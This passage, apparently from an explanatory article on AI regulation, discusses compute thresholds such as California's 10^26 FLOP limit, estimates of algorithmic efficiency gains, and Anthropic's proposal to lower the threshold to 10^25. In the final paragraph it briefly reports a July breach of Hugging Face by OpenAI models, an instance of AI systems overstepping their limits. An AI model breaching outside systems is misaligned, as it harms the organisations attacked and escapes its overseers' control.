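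The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He thought several of the smaller Opus models were probably below California's threshold. Sonnet models are smaller still, so Sonnet 4.6, for which Anthropic wrote a system card, is probably below it too.

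Compute is a poor measure because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older finding that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, then argues that the rate for recent models is between 16-fold and 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at about sixfold.

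If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with 10^25 operations could match a 10^26 model from about two years earlier. At sixfold a year the gap is about 15 months, and at 60-fold it is less than seven. Models below a fixed compute threshold therefore become more capable every year. Under the slower estimates, Ergo and Large 4 would still be some way behind the leaders on compute alone, but their developers can also learn from methods that others have published.

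Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another of its co-founders, called 10^26 a starting point that can miss capable models, and said that relying on it had left the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI models outside the rules. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The lower threshold could also bring Ergo and perhaps MAI-Thinking-1 under American disclosure rules, since Amazon and Microsoft easily pass any revenue test.
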